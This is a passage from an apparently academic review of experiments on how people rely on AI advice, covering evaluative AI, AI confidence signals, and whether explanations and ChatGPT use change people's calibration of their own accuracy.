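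A better reply is that most important decisions can't be checked the way a route through a maze can, as Fok and Weld acknowledge. Two loan applicants can have identical files, and one may repay while the other defaults, so no explanation of the file could verify the prediction. Fok and Weld therefore object to calling reliance appropriate only when the advice turns out to be right. They prefer "strategy-graded reliance", in which a person follows the AI when she can expect it to do better than she would. But they concede that the team may do worse if people misjudge how accurate they are relative to the AI. So for loans, their standard requires people to judge their own accuracy well, which reflection is supposed to help them do.

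Even when an answer can be checked, users need to know whether they are able to check it. Fok and Weld draw on research into groups, which found that someone who has solved a problem can demonstrate the solution only to people who know enough to recognise that it is right. Almost anyone can see whether a route through a maze crosses a wall, but a tenant who reads an AI's summary of a contract alongside the highlighted clause may misunderstand a legal term and still believe she has verified the summary.

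The officer also needs self-knowledge to judge whether checking is worth the effort. Suppose a wrong decision costs the bank £1,000, a check takes £60 worth of her time, and the software is wrong about one application in five. If she would catch half of its mistakes and never overturn a right answer, each check saves £100 on average, which is more than it costs. If she would catch only one mistake in five, it saves £40, which is less than it costs. An officer who overrates her ability to spot mistakes may therefore do checks that aren't worth her time, and one who underrates it may skip checks that are.

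### Evidence without a recommendation

Another proposal is to stop the AI from recommending anything. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, illustrates it with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller argues that researchers in explainable AI have mostly built systems that behave like Bluster. When he asked the audience at a talk which friend they would prefer, only three of more than 100 people chose Bluster.

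He calls the alternative evaluative AI, and illustrates it with a tool for diagnosing skin lesions:

1. The tool narrows down the options. Of seven possible diagnoses, it highlights three as likely, including melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, without picking one.
2. The doctor chooses a diagnosis to examine, such as basal cell carcinoma.
3. The tool shows the evidence on both sides. The lesion's colour, its position on the back, some scarring and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis. Its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it.
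4. The doctor examines another diagnosis, or compares two of them.
5. She decides, using what she knows about the patient as well as the evidence on the screen.

The order follows a theory of how people explain something unexpected. They think of possible causes, look for evidence for and against each, and settle on the one that fits best until something new turns up. In a study by Rudolph (2003) that Miller cites, trainee anaesthetists who fixed on their first idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. Trainees who reached an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. Miller's proposal always makes that evidence available, whereas an ordinary explanation mostly gives reasons to agree with the recommendation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study that adopts Miller's framework,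 warns that such explanations can push people into accepting a recommendation without question or rejecting it outright.

Miller is also wary of trying to replace intuition with deliberate reasoning. He cites research in which doctors diagnosing stomach and bowel conditions did better by intuition than by working through hypotheses systematically. A reflection prompt could do harm if it made such a doctor distrust a sound first impression. Evaluative AI lets the doctor start from that impression and test it.

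He limits the proposal to fairly important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to think about. He also acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence as well, and that weighing several options is unlikely to take less mental effort than considering one.

### Tests of evaluative AI

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with a measure called weight of evidence. It compares how common a feature is when a hypothesis is true with how common it is when the hypothesis is false:

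weight of evidence = log [ P(feature | hypothesis) ÷ P(feature | not hypothesis) ]

Suppose that 40 per cent of high-priced houses are very well built, compared with 10 per cent of other houses. The ratio is 4, so the weight, which is its logarithm, is positive, and good construction supports the hypothesis that a house is high-priced. If a third of all houses are high-priced, the odds before looking at construction are 1 to 2. Multiplying by 4 makes them 2 to 1, a probability of 67 per cent. A ratio below 1 gives a negative weight, which counts against the hypothesis.

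In the main experiment, 302 online participants judged whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence but not the answer it referred to. A third, the evaluative group, saw the evidence for and against all three prices but no answer.

| | AI's answer and evidence | Evidence only, answer hidden | Evidence on all three prices |
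|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The evaluative group followed the AI's mistakes much less often than the group that saw its answers, and took no longer, though it rejected a few more correct answers. It also had the best Brier score, which penalises people for being confident when wrong or doubtful when right. The improvement was modest. A participant who gave each of her answers a 50 per cent chance of being right would score 0.25, better than any group's average, so even the evaluative group's confidence was a poor guide to whether its answers were right.

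The AI was wrong about half of the houses, which favours any design that makes people agree with it less. Researchers often need an unusual number of errors to measure overreliance. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment with 35 trauma clinicians, describes having to include enough wrong recommendations to do this without making participants distrust the system. But if people had behaved the same way with an AI that was right about more than roughly 76 per cent of the houses, showing its answer would have led to more appropriate reliance than showing all the evidence.

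Le and colleagues also asked a separate group of 95 people to explain their choices. Those who saw evidence on all three prices used it more often than the other groups did, and some noticed when two prices had similar support. But for one high-priced house, the evidence pointed clearly to a medium price, and everyone chose medium. Withholding the recommendation didn't prevent the error, because the evidence came from the same model and contained the same mistake.

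A second test was less encouraging. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) included a group with no AI and a group that received both recommendations and evidence. Evidence without a recommendation didn't significantly improve decisions, and participants didn't engage much with it, as Miller had feared. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) shows that developers can build such systems for harder problems. Its tool presents evidence for and against skin cancer diagnoses from images, but building the tool doesn't show whether people will use the evidence well.

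Defenders of reflection can point out that evaluative AI already relies on some of what they recommend. Prudence begins with the user's own view, much like a reflection machine, and the user must be willing to look for evidence against that view and know when to overrule the evidence. Le and colleagues give the example of a doctor who ignores dense hair around a lesion because it is irrelevant, even though the model weights it heavily. Ignoring a feature is sensible if the doctor is right about what matters, but otherwise she is discarding good evidence. Evaluative AI therefore relies on people having a fair idea of where their knowledge is better than the model's.

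Prompting reflection could also help when people barely engage with the evidence, since a question might get them to read what they would otherwise skip. To avoid a similar effect, Le and colleagues kept the people who explained their choices out of the main experiment, because asking for reasons forces people to engage with the case and could have changed the results.

### Better confidence signals from the AI

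It may be simpler to improve what the AI reports about itself. An AI's confidence can have good or poor resolution, just as a person's can. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) shows that better resolution can matter more than a modest difference in accuracy.

Suppose the officer is right 55 per cent of the time alone. One assistant is right 66 per cent of the time but always reports the same confidence, so she can do no better than follow it every time. Another is right 55 per cent of the time, but reports high confidence when it is right and low confidence when it is wrong. She follows it in the 55 per cent of cases where its confidence is high and decides the rest herself. If she is still right in 55 per cent of those, she gains about 25 points, for a total of about 80 per cent. The arithmetic is the same as Avery's with the image classifier, except that a confidence score replaces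 the verifiable explanation.

Real confidence scores are less clear-cut, so Li and Steyvers measure resolution with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer comes with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. In their theory, the user follows the AI whenever its confidence implies that it is more likely to be right than she is, and otherwise keeps her own answer.

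They tested this with 110 online participants, who watched three-second animations of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was most common. In each of 100 trials, participants answered, rated their confidence, and saw the AI's answer and confidence. They could then change their minds before learning the correct answer. Each participant worked with one of five assistants.

| AI's accuracy | AI's resolution (AUC) | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
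|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

Among the assistants that were right 66 per cent of the time, better resolution led to better decisions. The assistant in the bottom row was 11 points less accurate, but people did significantly better with it than with any of the first three. Higher resolution also made participants more likely to outperform both the AI and their own unaided accuracy.

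This is strong evidence that a good confidence signal helps, at least in a simple task with immediate feedback. Such signals are harder to get in practice. Developers can often correct an AI's calibration by adjusting its scores, but improving its resolution usually requires changing the model or its training. Li and Steyvers found that resolution varied widely among language models and did not closely track their accuracy.

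The experiment also gave people unusual help in judging themselves. Everyone had to give an answer and rate their confidence before seeing the AI's, and they found out each time whether they had been right. So the results can't show how useful the AI's confidence would be to people who had never thought about their own confidence.

The theory itself assumes that users are perfectly calibrated, and its formula can be used to see what happens if they are not. Take two people who are both right 55 per cent of the time. One knows this, while the other believes that she is right 85 per cent of the time and so keeps her own answer too often. Both understand what the AI's confidence means, and the AI is right 66 per cent of the time. The formula then gives these results:

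| AI's resolution (AUC) | Accuracy of the person who believes 55% | Accuracy of the person who believes 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% |
| 0.76 | 71% | 62% |
| 0.89 | 76% | 71% |
| 0.99 | 82% | 81% |

When the AI's confidence has an AUC of 0.76, the overconfident person does worse than the AI would alone. With an AUC of 0.99, her overconfidence lowers her accuracy by about one point, because the AI's confidence is so often close to certainty that she defers to it when she should. Reflection would therefore have little to correct if the signal were nearly perfect. With weaker signals, a prompt that lowered her confidence to 55 per cent would raise her accuracy by several points, even if she got no better at telling which of her answers were wrong.

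## Whether explanations alone improve people's knowledge of their own ability

If an ordinary explanation of the AI already made people doubt themselves when they should, a separate reflection prompt would add little. The loan officer's list of reasons contains nothing about her own record, but if it shows that the software gives far more weight to self-employment than she has, she may wonder whether she has been misjudging self-employed applicants.

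Von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Knowing (Not) to Know*. In two experiments, some participants saw a global explanation of an AI before they started work, and all participants then chose which cases to delegate to it. The researchers recorded both how well participants expected to do and how well they did, but didn't ask them to reflect on their own reasoning.

### Estate agents and apartment prices

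In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents estimated the listing prices of apartments in large German cities. Each agent had four apartments and saw eight features of each, such as living space and year of construction. An estimate counted as correct if it came within 10 per cent of the listing price, and the ten agents with the most correct estimates won €50 each. For each apartment, the agent could rely on their own estimate or delegate the estimate to the AI, without seeing the AI's price first.

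All the agents first saw three example apartments with the AI's prices but not the real prices, so they couldn't tell how accurate the AI was. A randomly chosen group also saw a chart for each feature, showing how the AI's price changed with it. Some charts showed a simple pattern, such as a higher price for more living space. The chart for year of construction was U-shaped, because the AI priced very old and very new apartments higher than those from the 1960s. This group also saw Shapley values for the three examples and had to answer a question about the AI's logic. Everyone then stated what percentage of their own estimates they expected to be correct, and what percentage of the AI's.

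After deciding which apartments to delegate, the agents estimated the prices of all four anyway. This meant that delegating saved them no work, and that the researchers could compare how well each agent expected to do with how well they actually did.

| | No charts | Charts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy agents expected of themselves | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Their actual accuracy | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Overestimate | 43.3 points | 29.3 points |
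| Accuracy they expected of the AI | 63.8% | 68.7% |
| Share of apartments they delegated | 41% | 54% |
| Average error on apartments they kept | €477,712 | €289,856 |
| AI's average error on apartments they delegated | €130,366 | €91,992 |
| Average error on all apartments | €335,426 | €183,929 |

The agents were professionals, but they knew surprisingly little about their own accuracy. Without the charts, they expected to be right more than half the time and were right about one time in nine. The charts reduced their overestimate by 14 points. About three-quarters of this reduction came from lower confidence. The rest came from slightly better estimates, an improvement that could easily be due to chance. The agents' expectations of the AI didn't fall, which von Zahn and colleagues take as a sign that the agents were reassessing themselves and hadn't simply decided that the task was hard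 for everyone.

Agents who saw the charts also delegated more, and the average error on all apartments fell by 45 per cent. Delegating more would have reduced the error whichever extra apartments they chose, because the AI was much more accurate than they were. At the error rates of the group without charts, raising the share of delegated apartments from 41 to 54 per cent would have cut the average error by about €45,000, but it actually fell by about €151,000. The rest of the fall must be due to better choices about which apartments to keep, better pricing of those apartments, or chance.

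But if the AI had priced every apartment, its average error would have been €113,524, about €70,000 less than that of the agents who saw the charts. Even those agents would have done better to delegate everything. Perfect judgement about when to delegate, which means always choosing the more accurate of the agent and the AI, would have reduced the average error by about another €21,000, to €92,450.

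### Whether the charts taught agents to price apartments

The agents might have made smaller errors because the charts taught them something about prices. To test this, von Zahn and colleagues had each agent make one of the four delegation decisions "uninformed", before seeing any of the apartment's features. The agent then can't sense that the apartment will be hard to price. So if the charts only helped agents choose which apartments to keep, they should make no difference to errors on apartments kept uninformed. If the charts taught agents to price better, those errors should shrink too.

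The charts reduced errors by about €174,000 on apartments that agents kept after seeing the features. On apartments they kept without seeing the features, the difference was only €718. Agents who saw the charts also weighted each feature about the same in their own estimates as agents who didn't. Both results suggest that the charts improved agents' choices about which apartments to keep, but not their pricing.

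The test is less conclusive than it looks because agents kept only 77 apartments blind. The published p-value of 0.993 implies a margin of error of roughly €160,000, so agents could have learned a good deal from the charts without the test detecting it. Participants in the second experiment, who each made five blind decisions, also showed no sign of learning, which strengthens the conclusion.

In the same analysis, agents without the charts made errors about €139,000 larger on apartments they kept after seeing the features than on those they kept blind. Their choices were therefore worse than blind ones, although the evidence is statistically weak. With the charts, errors were about €35,000 smaller on the apartments agents kept after seeing the features. Much of the charts' benefit may therefore have come from stopping agents from keeping the apartments they were worst at pricing.

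Location may explain how. Delegation rose by 37 percentage points for apartments in Munich and 31 for those in Berlin. The charts showed that being in either city had a large and variable effect on the AI's price. Von Zahn and colleagues suggest that agents took this as a sign that prices there are especially hard to estimate. An agent could then follow a simple rule, such as delegating every Munich apartment to the AI, without being able to tell which individual apartments were difficult. The rule would also do well if performance were measured in euros, because the same percentage error is a larger sum on an expensive apartment.

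### Easy and hard loans

The second experiment could measure resolution because participants rated their confidence for every case, whereas agents in the first had rated it only once, for the whole task. Von Zahn and colleagues recruited 200 people who worked in finance and insurance, and analysed the responses of 152 after excluding those who hadn't paid attention. Participants judged whether borrowers had repaid 30 real loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending platform. They saw six details of each loan, such as its purpose and the borrower's income and job title, and knew that half the loans had ended in default. They decided whether to delegate each loan to the AI without seeing its prediction, and made five of these decisions before seeing any of the loan's details.

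The main results were similar to those for the estate agents. The charts, which now came with written descriptions, reduced the average overestimate from 11.8 points to 4.2. Delegation rose from 53.5 to 59.1 per cent of loans, and the share of correct predictions, including the AI's on delegated loans, rose from 63.2 to 66 per cent.

To study resolution, the researchers classed each loan as easy or hard, based on how an earlier group had judged the loans without an AI. A loan was easy if at least 70 per cent of that group had judged it correctly, and hard otherwise. About three loans in ten were easy.

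| | Easy loans | Hard loans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the earlier group | 80.5% | 46.2% | 34.3 points |
| Confidence without charts | 69.8% | 67.5% | 2.3 points |
| Confidence with charts | 66.2% | 61.0% | 5.2 points |

Without the charts, participants were almost as confident about loans that people usually got wrong as about those they usually got right. With the charts, the difference in confidence more than doubled, but it was still only about 15 per cent of the difference in accuracy. Participants remained about 15 points too confident about the hard loans, on which the earlier group had been right less than half the time. They had already been underconfident about the easy loans, and the charts made this slightly worse.

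Two results support taking the small improvement seriously. The charts lowered confidence nearly twice as much on the hard loans as on the easy ones. If they had merely scaled down everyone's ratings, confidence would have fallen more on the easy loans, where it started higher. When participants decided without seeing a loan's details, confidence fell about equally on both, as one would expect if they needed those details to judge how hard the loan was.

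The rise in correct predictions also suggests that people chose better which loans to delegate. The AI predicted at most 70 per cent of the loans correctly, and people about 56 per cent. Delegating another 5.6 per cent of loans at random would therefore have raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, but it rose by 2.8. The gain was only just statistically significant, so some of it could be due to chance.

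However, the researchers judged how hard each loan was by how other people had done on it. Their measure therefore shows whether participants noticed which loans were hard in general, not whether they knew which ones they themselves would get wrong. For example, someone who used to run a restaurant might rightly be confident about a loan to a restaurant owner that most people misjudge, but her confidence would lower her score.

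### Lower confidence and better self-knowledge

Participants in both experiments started out overconfident on average, so anything that lowered their confidence a little would have improved their calibration. A message saying that most people overestimate themselves might have had the same effect, and so might unreadable charts. Neither experiment included a group that received anything like this, so the improvement in calibration doesn't show that people learned anything specific about their own ability.

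The first experiment adds to this doubt, because the charts didn't change what agents believed about how the AI weighed the features. If agents hadn't learned how the AI worked, they probably couldn't have compared its logic with their own. The charts may just have made pricing seem more complicated than they had thought. Only the group with charts had to answer the question about the AI's logic, and trying to answer it could also have lowered their confidence. In the experiments by Meyers and colleagues, people who had tried to explain a zipper also rated their understanding of snow lower.

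The results for easy and hard loans are the best evidence against this objection, because general discouragement wouldn't lower confidence more on the hard loans. The 2.9-point widening in the table is therefore better evidence of self-knowledge than the much larger changes in average confidence.

A drop in confidence can also do harm when the confidence was justified. Suppose the imaginary loan officer knows that she judges 70 per cent of applications correctly on her own, but charts like the agents' lower her estimate to 60 per cent, so she delegates more. This still helps if the software is right 80 per cent of the time. If it were right only 60 per cent of the time, she would lose ten correct decisions for every hundred extra applications she delegated at random. In the first experiment the AI was far more accurate than the agents, so unjustified self-doubt was unlikely to make their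 decisions much worse.

Von Zahn and colleagues recognise this risk. In the abstract of their earlier working paper, they mention the potential downside of lowering people's confidence even when they perform well. In the published article, they warn that experts may delegate to the AI tasks they are well suited to do themselves. They suggest that employers pair explanations with training and feedback to help employees keep justified confidence.

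The researchers also estimated that better calibration accounted for 23 per cent of the estate agents' extra delegation (range 8 to 38) and 38 per cent of their improvement on apartments they did not delegate (a very wide range of 21 to 133). In the loan experiment, changes in people's confidence about individual loans accounted for roughly all of the extra delegation and 57 per cent of the improvement in performance.

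These estimates need more assumptions than the basic comparison between groups. Von Zahn and colleagues randomly assigned the charts, so they can say that the charts increased delegation. But they didn't randomly assign calibration, so to estimate its effect they have to assume that nothing else the charts changed is mixed up with it. Trust in the AI could be, because the charts raised it too. In a separate analysis, trust accounted for 31 per cent of the agents' extra delegation but none of the improvement in their choices. Controlling for agents' expectations of the AI made little difference to the results.

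The calibration score is expected accuracy minus actual accuracy, so an agent who prices badly will tend to have both a poor score and large errors, even if neither causes the other. The researchers used a statistical method intended to remove this overlap. But people can't see their own calibration scores and can act only on how confident they feel, so the results on how often people delegated also fit a simpler explanation, that less confident people delegate more.

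### Disagreement with the AI as a source of self-doubt

Von Zahn and colleagues expected an explanation's effect to depend on whether people recognised their own thinking in it. An explanation that matches their logic is easy to follow and feels right, which should make them more confident. If the AI relies on something they had ignored, the surprise should make them less confident. The researchers give the example of a loan officer who notices that the AI gives a lot of weight to whether an applicant is a new client, and concludes that she may be worse at judging new clients than she thought.

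In the loan experiment, participants rated how similar the AI's approach was to their own on a seven-point scale. In the chart group, confidence fell among people who gave a rating of 5 or lower, and it fell more on the hard loans. It hardly changed among those who gave a 6 or 7, apart from a weak sign of an increase on the easy loans. Seeing that the AI's approach differed from their own therefore seemed to make people doubt themselves. The working paper's abstract said that the effects occurred "only" where the AI's logic differed from people's own, but the published article says "primarily".

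This result is suggestive, but the researchers didn't randomly assign how similar the AI's approach seemed. Confident people may be more inclined to think that a competent system works the way they do. If so, the people who saw little similarity may have been less confident from the start, yet the researchers compared them with everyone in the group without charts. A rating of 5 also leans slightly toward agreement, so the people counted as noticing a conflict included some who thought the AI's approach was fairly similar to theirs. Von Zahn and colleagues call for experiments that manipulate both initial overconfidence and perceived similarity.

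If the result holds, explanations, like prompts that appear only when users are surprised, don't help users notice mistakes they share with the software. A chart of the software's logic would give the loan officer no reason to reconsider such a mistake.

She also can't tell from the disagreement whether she or the model is wrong. A model that had learned a coincidence in old loan records would differ from her just as visibly as one that had learned a real pattern. Von Zahn and colleagues warn that explanations of misleading models could lower people's confidence without good reason, but they didn't test such a model.

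### When people hold on to their beliefs

Three of the same researchers had earlier found that people often resist explanations that contradict them. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) asked 607 laypeople to decide whether to lend money to strangers in a game. Participants who lent their ten units doubled their money if the borrower repaid and lost it if the borrower didn't. They saw ten of each borrower's traits, including patience, competitiveness and agreeableness. Participants made ten decisions alone, then 20 with an AI's predictions, then the original ten again without help. The only difference between the two groups was that one also saw local explanations in the middle stage.

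At first, participants gave the most weight to agreeableness. The explanations showed that it had little influence on the AI, and participants gave it 45 per cent less weight while they could see the explanations. They returned to their original view once the explanations were removed. Participants were also suspicious of competitive borrowers from the start, and the explanations supported this suspicion. They more than doubled the weight they gave competitiveness, and continued to give it that much afterwards.

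This made their decisions worse. People who saw explanations made the more profitable choice 57.5 per cent of the time, compared with 63.1 per cent for those who saw only the predictions. When the AI predicted that one of the most competitive borrowers would repay, people with explanations refused to lend 46.5 per cent of the time, compared with 21.2 per cent for people without them. The explanations had strengthened a partly correct belief so much that people relied on it too heavily.

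Bauer and colleagues also tested 153 property experts, who estimated how much features such as a balcony added to an apartment's price. Experts who saw explanations changed their beliefs more than those who saw only the AI's predictions. But their new beliefs followed an explanation about 50 per cent more closely when it pointed the same way as their earlier beliefs.

In one paper, disagreement made people doubt themselves, while in the other they often held on to their beliefs. These findings are compatible because the papers measured different things. The loan officer could go on believing that self-employment matters little and still feel less sure of her judgement. The estate agents became less confident without changing how they weighed the features. That kind of doubt is useful mainly to someone who can hand the case over, because it doesn't improve their own decision.

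The form of the explanation may also matter. Von Zahn and colleagues suggest that people notice what they have overlooked more easily with an overview of the AI's logic than with a series of local explanations, but no experiment discussed here compares the two under the same conditions. The loan officer's screen shows a recommendation with local reasons and leaves the decision to her, so it is closer to the setting of *Expl(AI)ned* than to the one that produced the more encouraging results.

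### Shared mistakes in radiology reports

One study suggests that local explanations can help when a person and an AI would make the same mistake. Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology reports*, asked 4,302 online workers to judge whether a sentence from a radiology report described something normal or abnormal. One group worked alone, another saw an AI's answer, and a third saw both the answer and the words that had most influenced it, such as "normal" and "clear". The researchers used two versions of the AI, one that judged about 70 per cent of the sentences correctly and one that judged about 89 per cent correctly. At least three workers judged each sentence in each condition, and the researchers counted the majority's answer.

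The explanations helped most on sentences that the group working alone had got wrong. When the AI was right about these, explanations raised the share of correct answers from 76 to 89 per cent. When the AI was also wrong, they raised it from 25 to 50 per cent. On sentences that the group working alone had got right, the explanations made no clear difference.

Genc and colleagues think that the explanations made people monitor their own reasoning. They draw on a study by Jussupow and colleagues (2021), in which physicians weighed their belief in their own competence against their belief in the AI's when its advice contradicted their first view. Genc and colleagues add that a bad explanation can cast doubt even on advice that someone agrees with. If the AI gives a poor reason for an answer, a person who had the same answer may wonder whether her own reason was any better.

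The experiment can't show that this happened. Each worker judged only one sentence, once, so nobody had recorded a first answer to change. The answers that Genc and colleagues call the "initial framing" came from other people, in the group without an AI, as did the measure of self-confidence. Explanations helped more on sentences those people had felt unsure about, but those sentences may simply have been harder.

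The shared mistakes also have a simpler explanation. When the AI was wrong, it often gave absurd reasons, citing words such as "left" or "canal" as signs of an abnormality. A reader who notices this has good reason to reject the AI's answer, and with only two options, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one. She can do this without thinking about her own reasoning. The result is better evidence that people can catch an AI's mistakes when its reasons are visibly bad, as advocates of checking would expect.

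The paper is also inconsistent about when explanations help. Its abstract says they were more effective when the AI was confident, but its results show a clear benefit when the AI's confidence was low and almost none when it was high. The pattern in the results would be more useful in practice, because people most need help with low-confidence answers.

### Confidence in understanding the AI

Explanations may also mislead people about how well they can judge the AI. In von Zahn and colleagues' study, the charts raised the estate agents' trust in the AI by almost one point on a seven-point scale. But agents who had seen the charts were no better at guessing what price the AI would give each apartment than those who hadn't.

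This fits Chromik and colleagues' finding that people without technical training felt they understood a lending model until the researchers tested them. The same charts might therefore give an estate agent a more realistic view of his own pricing but too high an opinion of how well he understands the AI. Doubt about his pricing leads him to delegate more, while misplaced confidence in his understanding could stop him noticing that the AI is unsuited to a particular apartment.

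Testing people's understanding might correct this misplaced confidence. Suppose the loan officer's screen displayed the question "What would the software predict for this applicant?" If she couldn't answer, she would learn that she understood the software less well than she thought.

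## Whether fluent explanations from language models inflate self-confidence

Von Zahn and colleagues' charts made people less sure of themselves, but explanations from language models could have the opposite effect. They are written confidently, and a loan officer who reads three clear paragraphs on why to refuse an applicant may feel that she has thought the case through herself. Experiments have shown that people who work with a language model overestimate how well they did. It is much less certain whether the model's explanations cause this.

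### Law-school problems solved with ChatGPT

*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025) reports the research behind Forshaw's claim that ChatGPT users scored higher but overestimated themselves. Participants answered 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). ChatGPT was open beside each problem, and participants had to send it at least one message before answering. At the end they estimated how many they had got right.

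The first study compared its 246 participants with 3,543 people from earlier research by Jansen and colleagues (2021). Those people had solved the same problems without AI and scored 9.45 on average. The second study had its own comparison group and promised a bonus for accurate self-estimates.

| | People | Actual score (of 20) | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT | 246 | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
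| Study 2, with ChatGPT | 245 | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Study 2, without AI | 207 | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

ChatGPT raised scores by about three and a half points in both studies, but its users still scored slightly lower than ChatGPT did alone (13.65). They overestimated their scores by nearly four points, but so did the people who worked without it. In the first study, the ChatGPT users' bias was about twice that of Jansen and colleagues' participants, according to a statistical model. The second study, which recruited both groups itself, found no clear difference. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, includes a diagram in which AI widens the gap between actual and estimated performance, but the second study doesn't support this.

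In the second study, ChatGPT improved people's answers but made little difference to how well their confidence distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. This resolution was poor in both groups, with an average AUC of 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without it, where 0.5 would be guessing.

Participants may also have been overrating ChatGPT more than themselves. Nearly 60 per cent of those in the first study described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the problem and taking its answer. For them, estimating their own score largely meant estimating ChatGPT's. After the test, participants thought that ChatGPT alone would get about 18 of the 20 problems right, over four more than it did. (A few impossible answers above 20 affected this average, but it was also about 18 in the subgroups that show no sign of them.)

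By contrast, their estimate of their unaided ability hardly changed. Before the test they thought they would get 11.64 problems right without ChatGPT, and afterwards they thought they would have got 11.61. If working with a fluent AI made people think more highly of their own reasoning, this figure should have risen. The 20 hard problems may have lowered their opinion of themselves and hidden a rise, and no comparison group answered the same question to rule this out. Still, a prompt asking these people "how good are you at logic?" would not have revealed their larger mistake, which was about the AI.

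In both studies, people who claimed more technical knowledge of AI tended to overestimate their scores slightly more.

### Weak and strong performers

Weak performers usually overestimate themselves and strong ones underestimate themselves, a pattern psychologists call the Dunning–Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues report that this pattern disappeared among ChatGPT users, even though weak performers judged themselves no more accurately.

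In the first study, the lowest-scoring group got 10.8 problems right on average and estimated 15.3, while the highest-scoring group got 16 and estimated 17.7. The weakest participants therefore still overestimated themselves most. The claim that the effect disappeared rests on the statistical model, which in simplified form is:

estimated share correct = Φ( (skill + bias) ÷ noise )

Φ is a standard curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A positive bias raises everyone's estimate. Noise above 1 pulls estimates towards the middle, as if people knew little about their own skill, so weak performers guess too high and strong ones too low. In the first study, the bias was 0.23 and the noise 1.78 for people without AI, compared with 0.45 and 1.01 for ChatGPT users. Those values imply the following estimates:

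| Actual score (of 20) | Estimate without AI | Estimate with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| 16 | 14.5 | 18.0 |

Weak performers overestimate themselves by about three points with or without AI. Strong performers underestimate themselves without AI but overestimate themselves with it, which narrows the gap in self-assessment error between the two groups.

The second study found a similar drop in noise, from 1.53 without AI to 1.13 with it. But ChatGPT also pushed most people's scores into a narrow range around 14, leaving few very weak or very strong performers to compare. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT may simply have made people about equally skilled while leaving them unaware of how well they did.

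### Answers, summaries and full traces

These studies don't show what effect ChatGPT's explanations had, because participants could ask it anything. *Explaining Too Much?*, a follow-up by Fernandes, Kosch and colleagues (2026), varied the explanation. Its 569 participants solved ten LSAT-style problems with an AI that gave only its answer, its answer with a summary of its reasoning, or a full reasoning trace.

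| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score (of 10) | 6.19 | 6.08 | 5.45 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 2.37 | 3.16 |
| Estimated score (sum of the two) | 7.93 | 8.45 | 8.61 |
| Standard deviation of the overestimate | 2.06 | 6.09 | 6.31 |
| Standardised effect | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

The more reasoning people saw, the more they overestimated their scores. Compared with the answer-only group, people who saw full traces estimated their scores 0.68 points higher and actually scored 0.74 points lower. About half of the difference in overestimation between these groups therefore came from worse answers rather than higher self-estimates.

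The spread of the overestimates is a more serious problem. On a ten-item test with these averages, estimates between 0 and 10 cannot produce a standard deviation above about 4.7 in the full-trace group or 5.1 in the summary group. The reported standard deviations are above 6, so some participants probably entered impossible estimates, such as percentages. One person in each group typing 90 instead of 9 would account for nearly all the extra spread and raise the group's average by about 0.4 points. Without that error, the estimated scores would be roughly 8.2 for full traces and 8.0 for summaries, hardly more than the 7.9 for answers alone. A larger number of smaller errors would distort the averages even more.

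The spread also explains why the groups rank differently by standardised effect. This effect is the average overestimate divided by its standard deviation, so the answer-only group has the largest effect even though it overestimated least. Until the researchers publish a cleaned or more detailed analysis, neither ranking is reliable.

The full-trace group also used a different model and interface from the other groups. The answer-only and summary groups used GPT-5, which doesn't show its full traces, so the full-trace group used another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b. The researchers chose problems on which the two models did equally well (each got five of the ten right), but their explanations may not have been equally clear. People in the full-trace group also had to press a button to see the AI's final answer, and could continue without seeing it. The button was meant to make them form their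 own view first, a kind of cognitive forcing. The study therefore can't show whether the trace, the model or the button lowered their scores.

Fernandes and colleagues describe these findings as preliminary. They were still analysing participants' confidence in individual answers, their trust in the AI and their mental effort. The clearest result so far is that the full-trace group scored lower, which is a reason not to assume that showing more reasoning helps.

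### Advice at random

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, tested more directly whether AI advice changes people's confidence in themselves. Participants planned events such as a camping trip and an office recruitment event, and rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI before and after each one. In the first experiment, 200 people chose whether to see advice from ChatGPT, and those who were less confident in themselves asked for it more often. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 146 people to see advice on two of their four events and 154 to see none.

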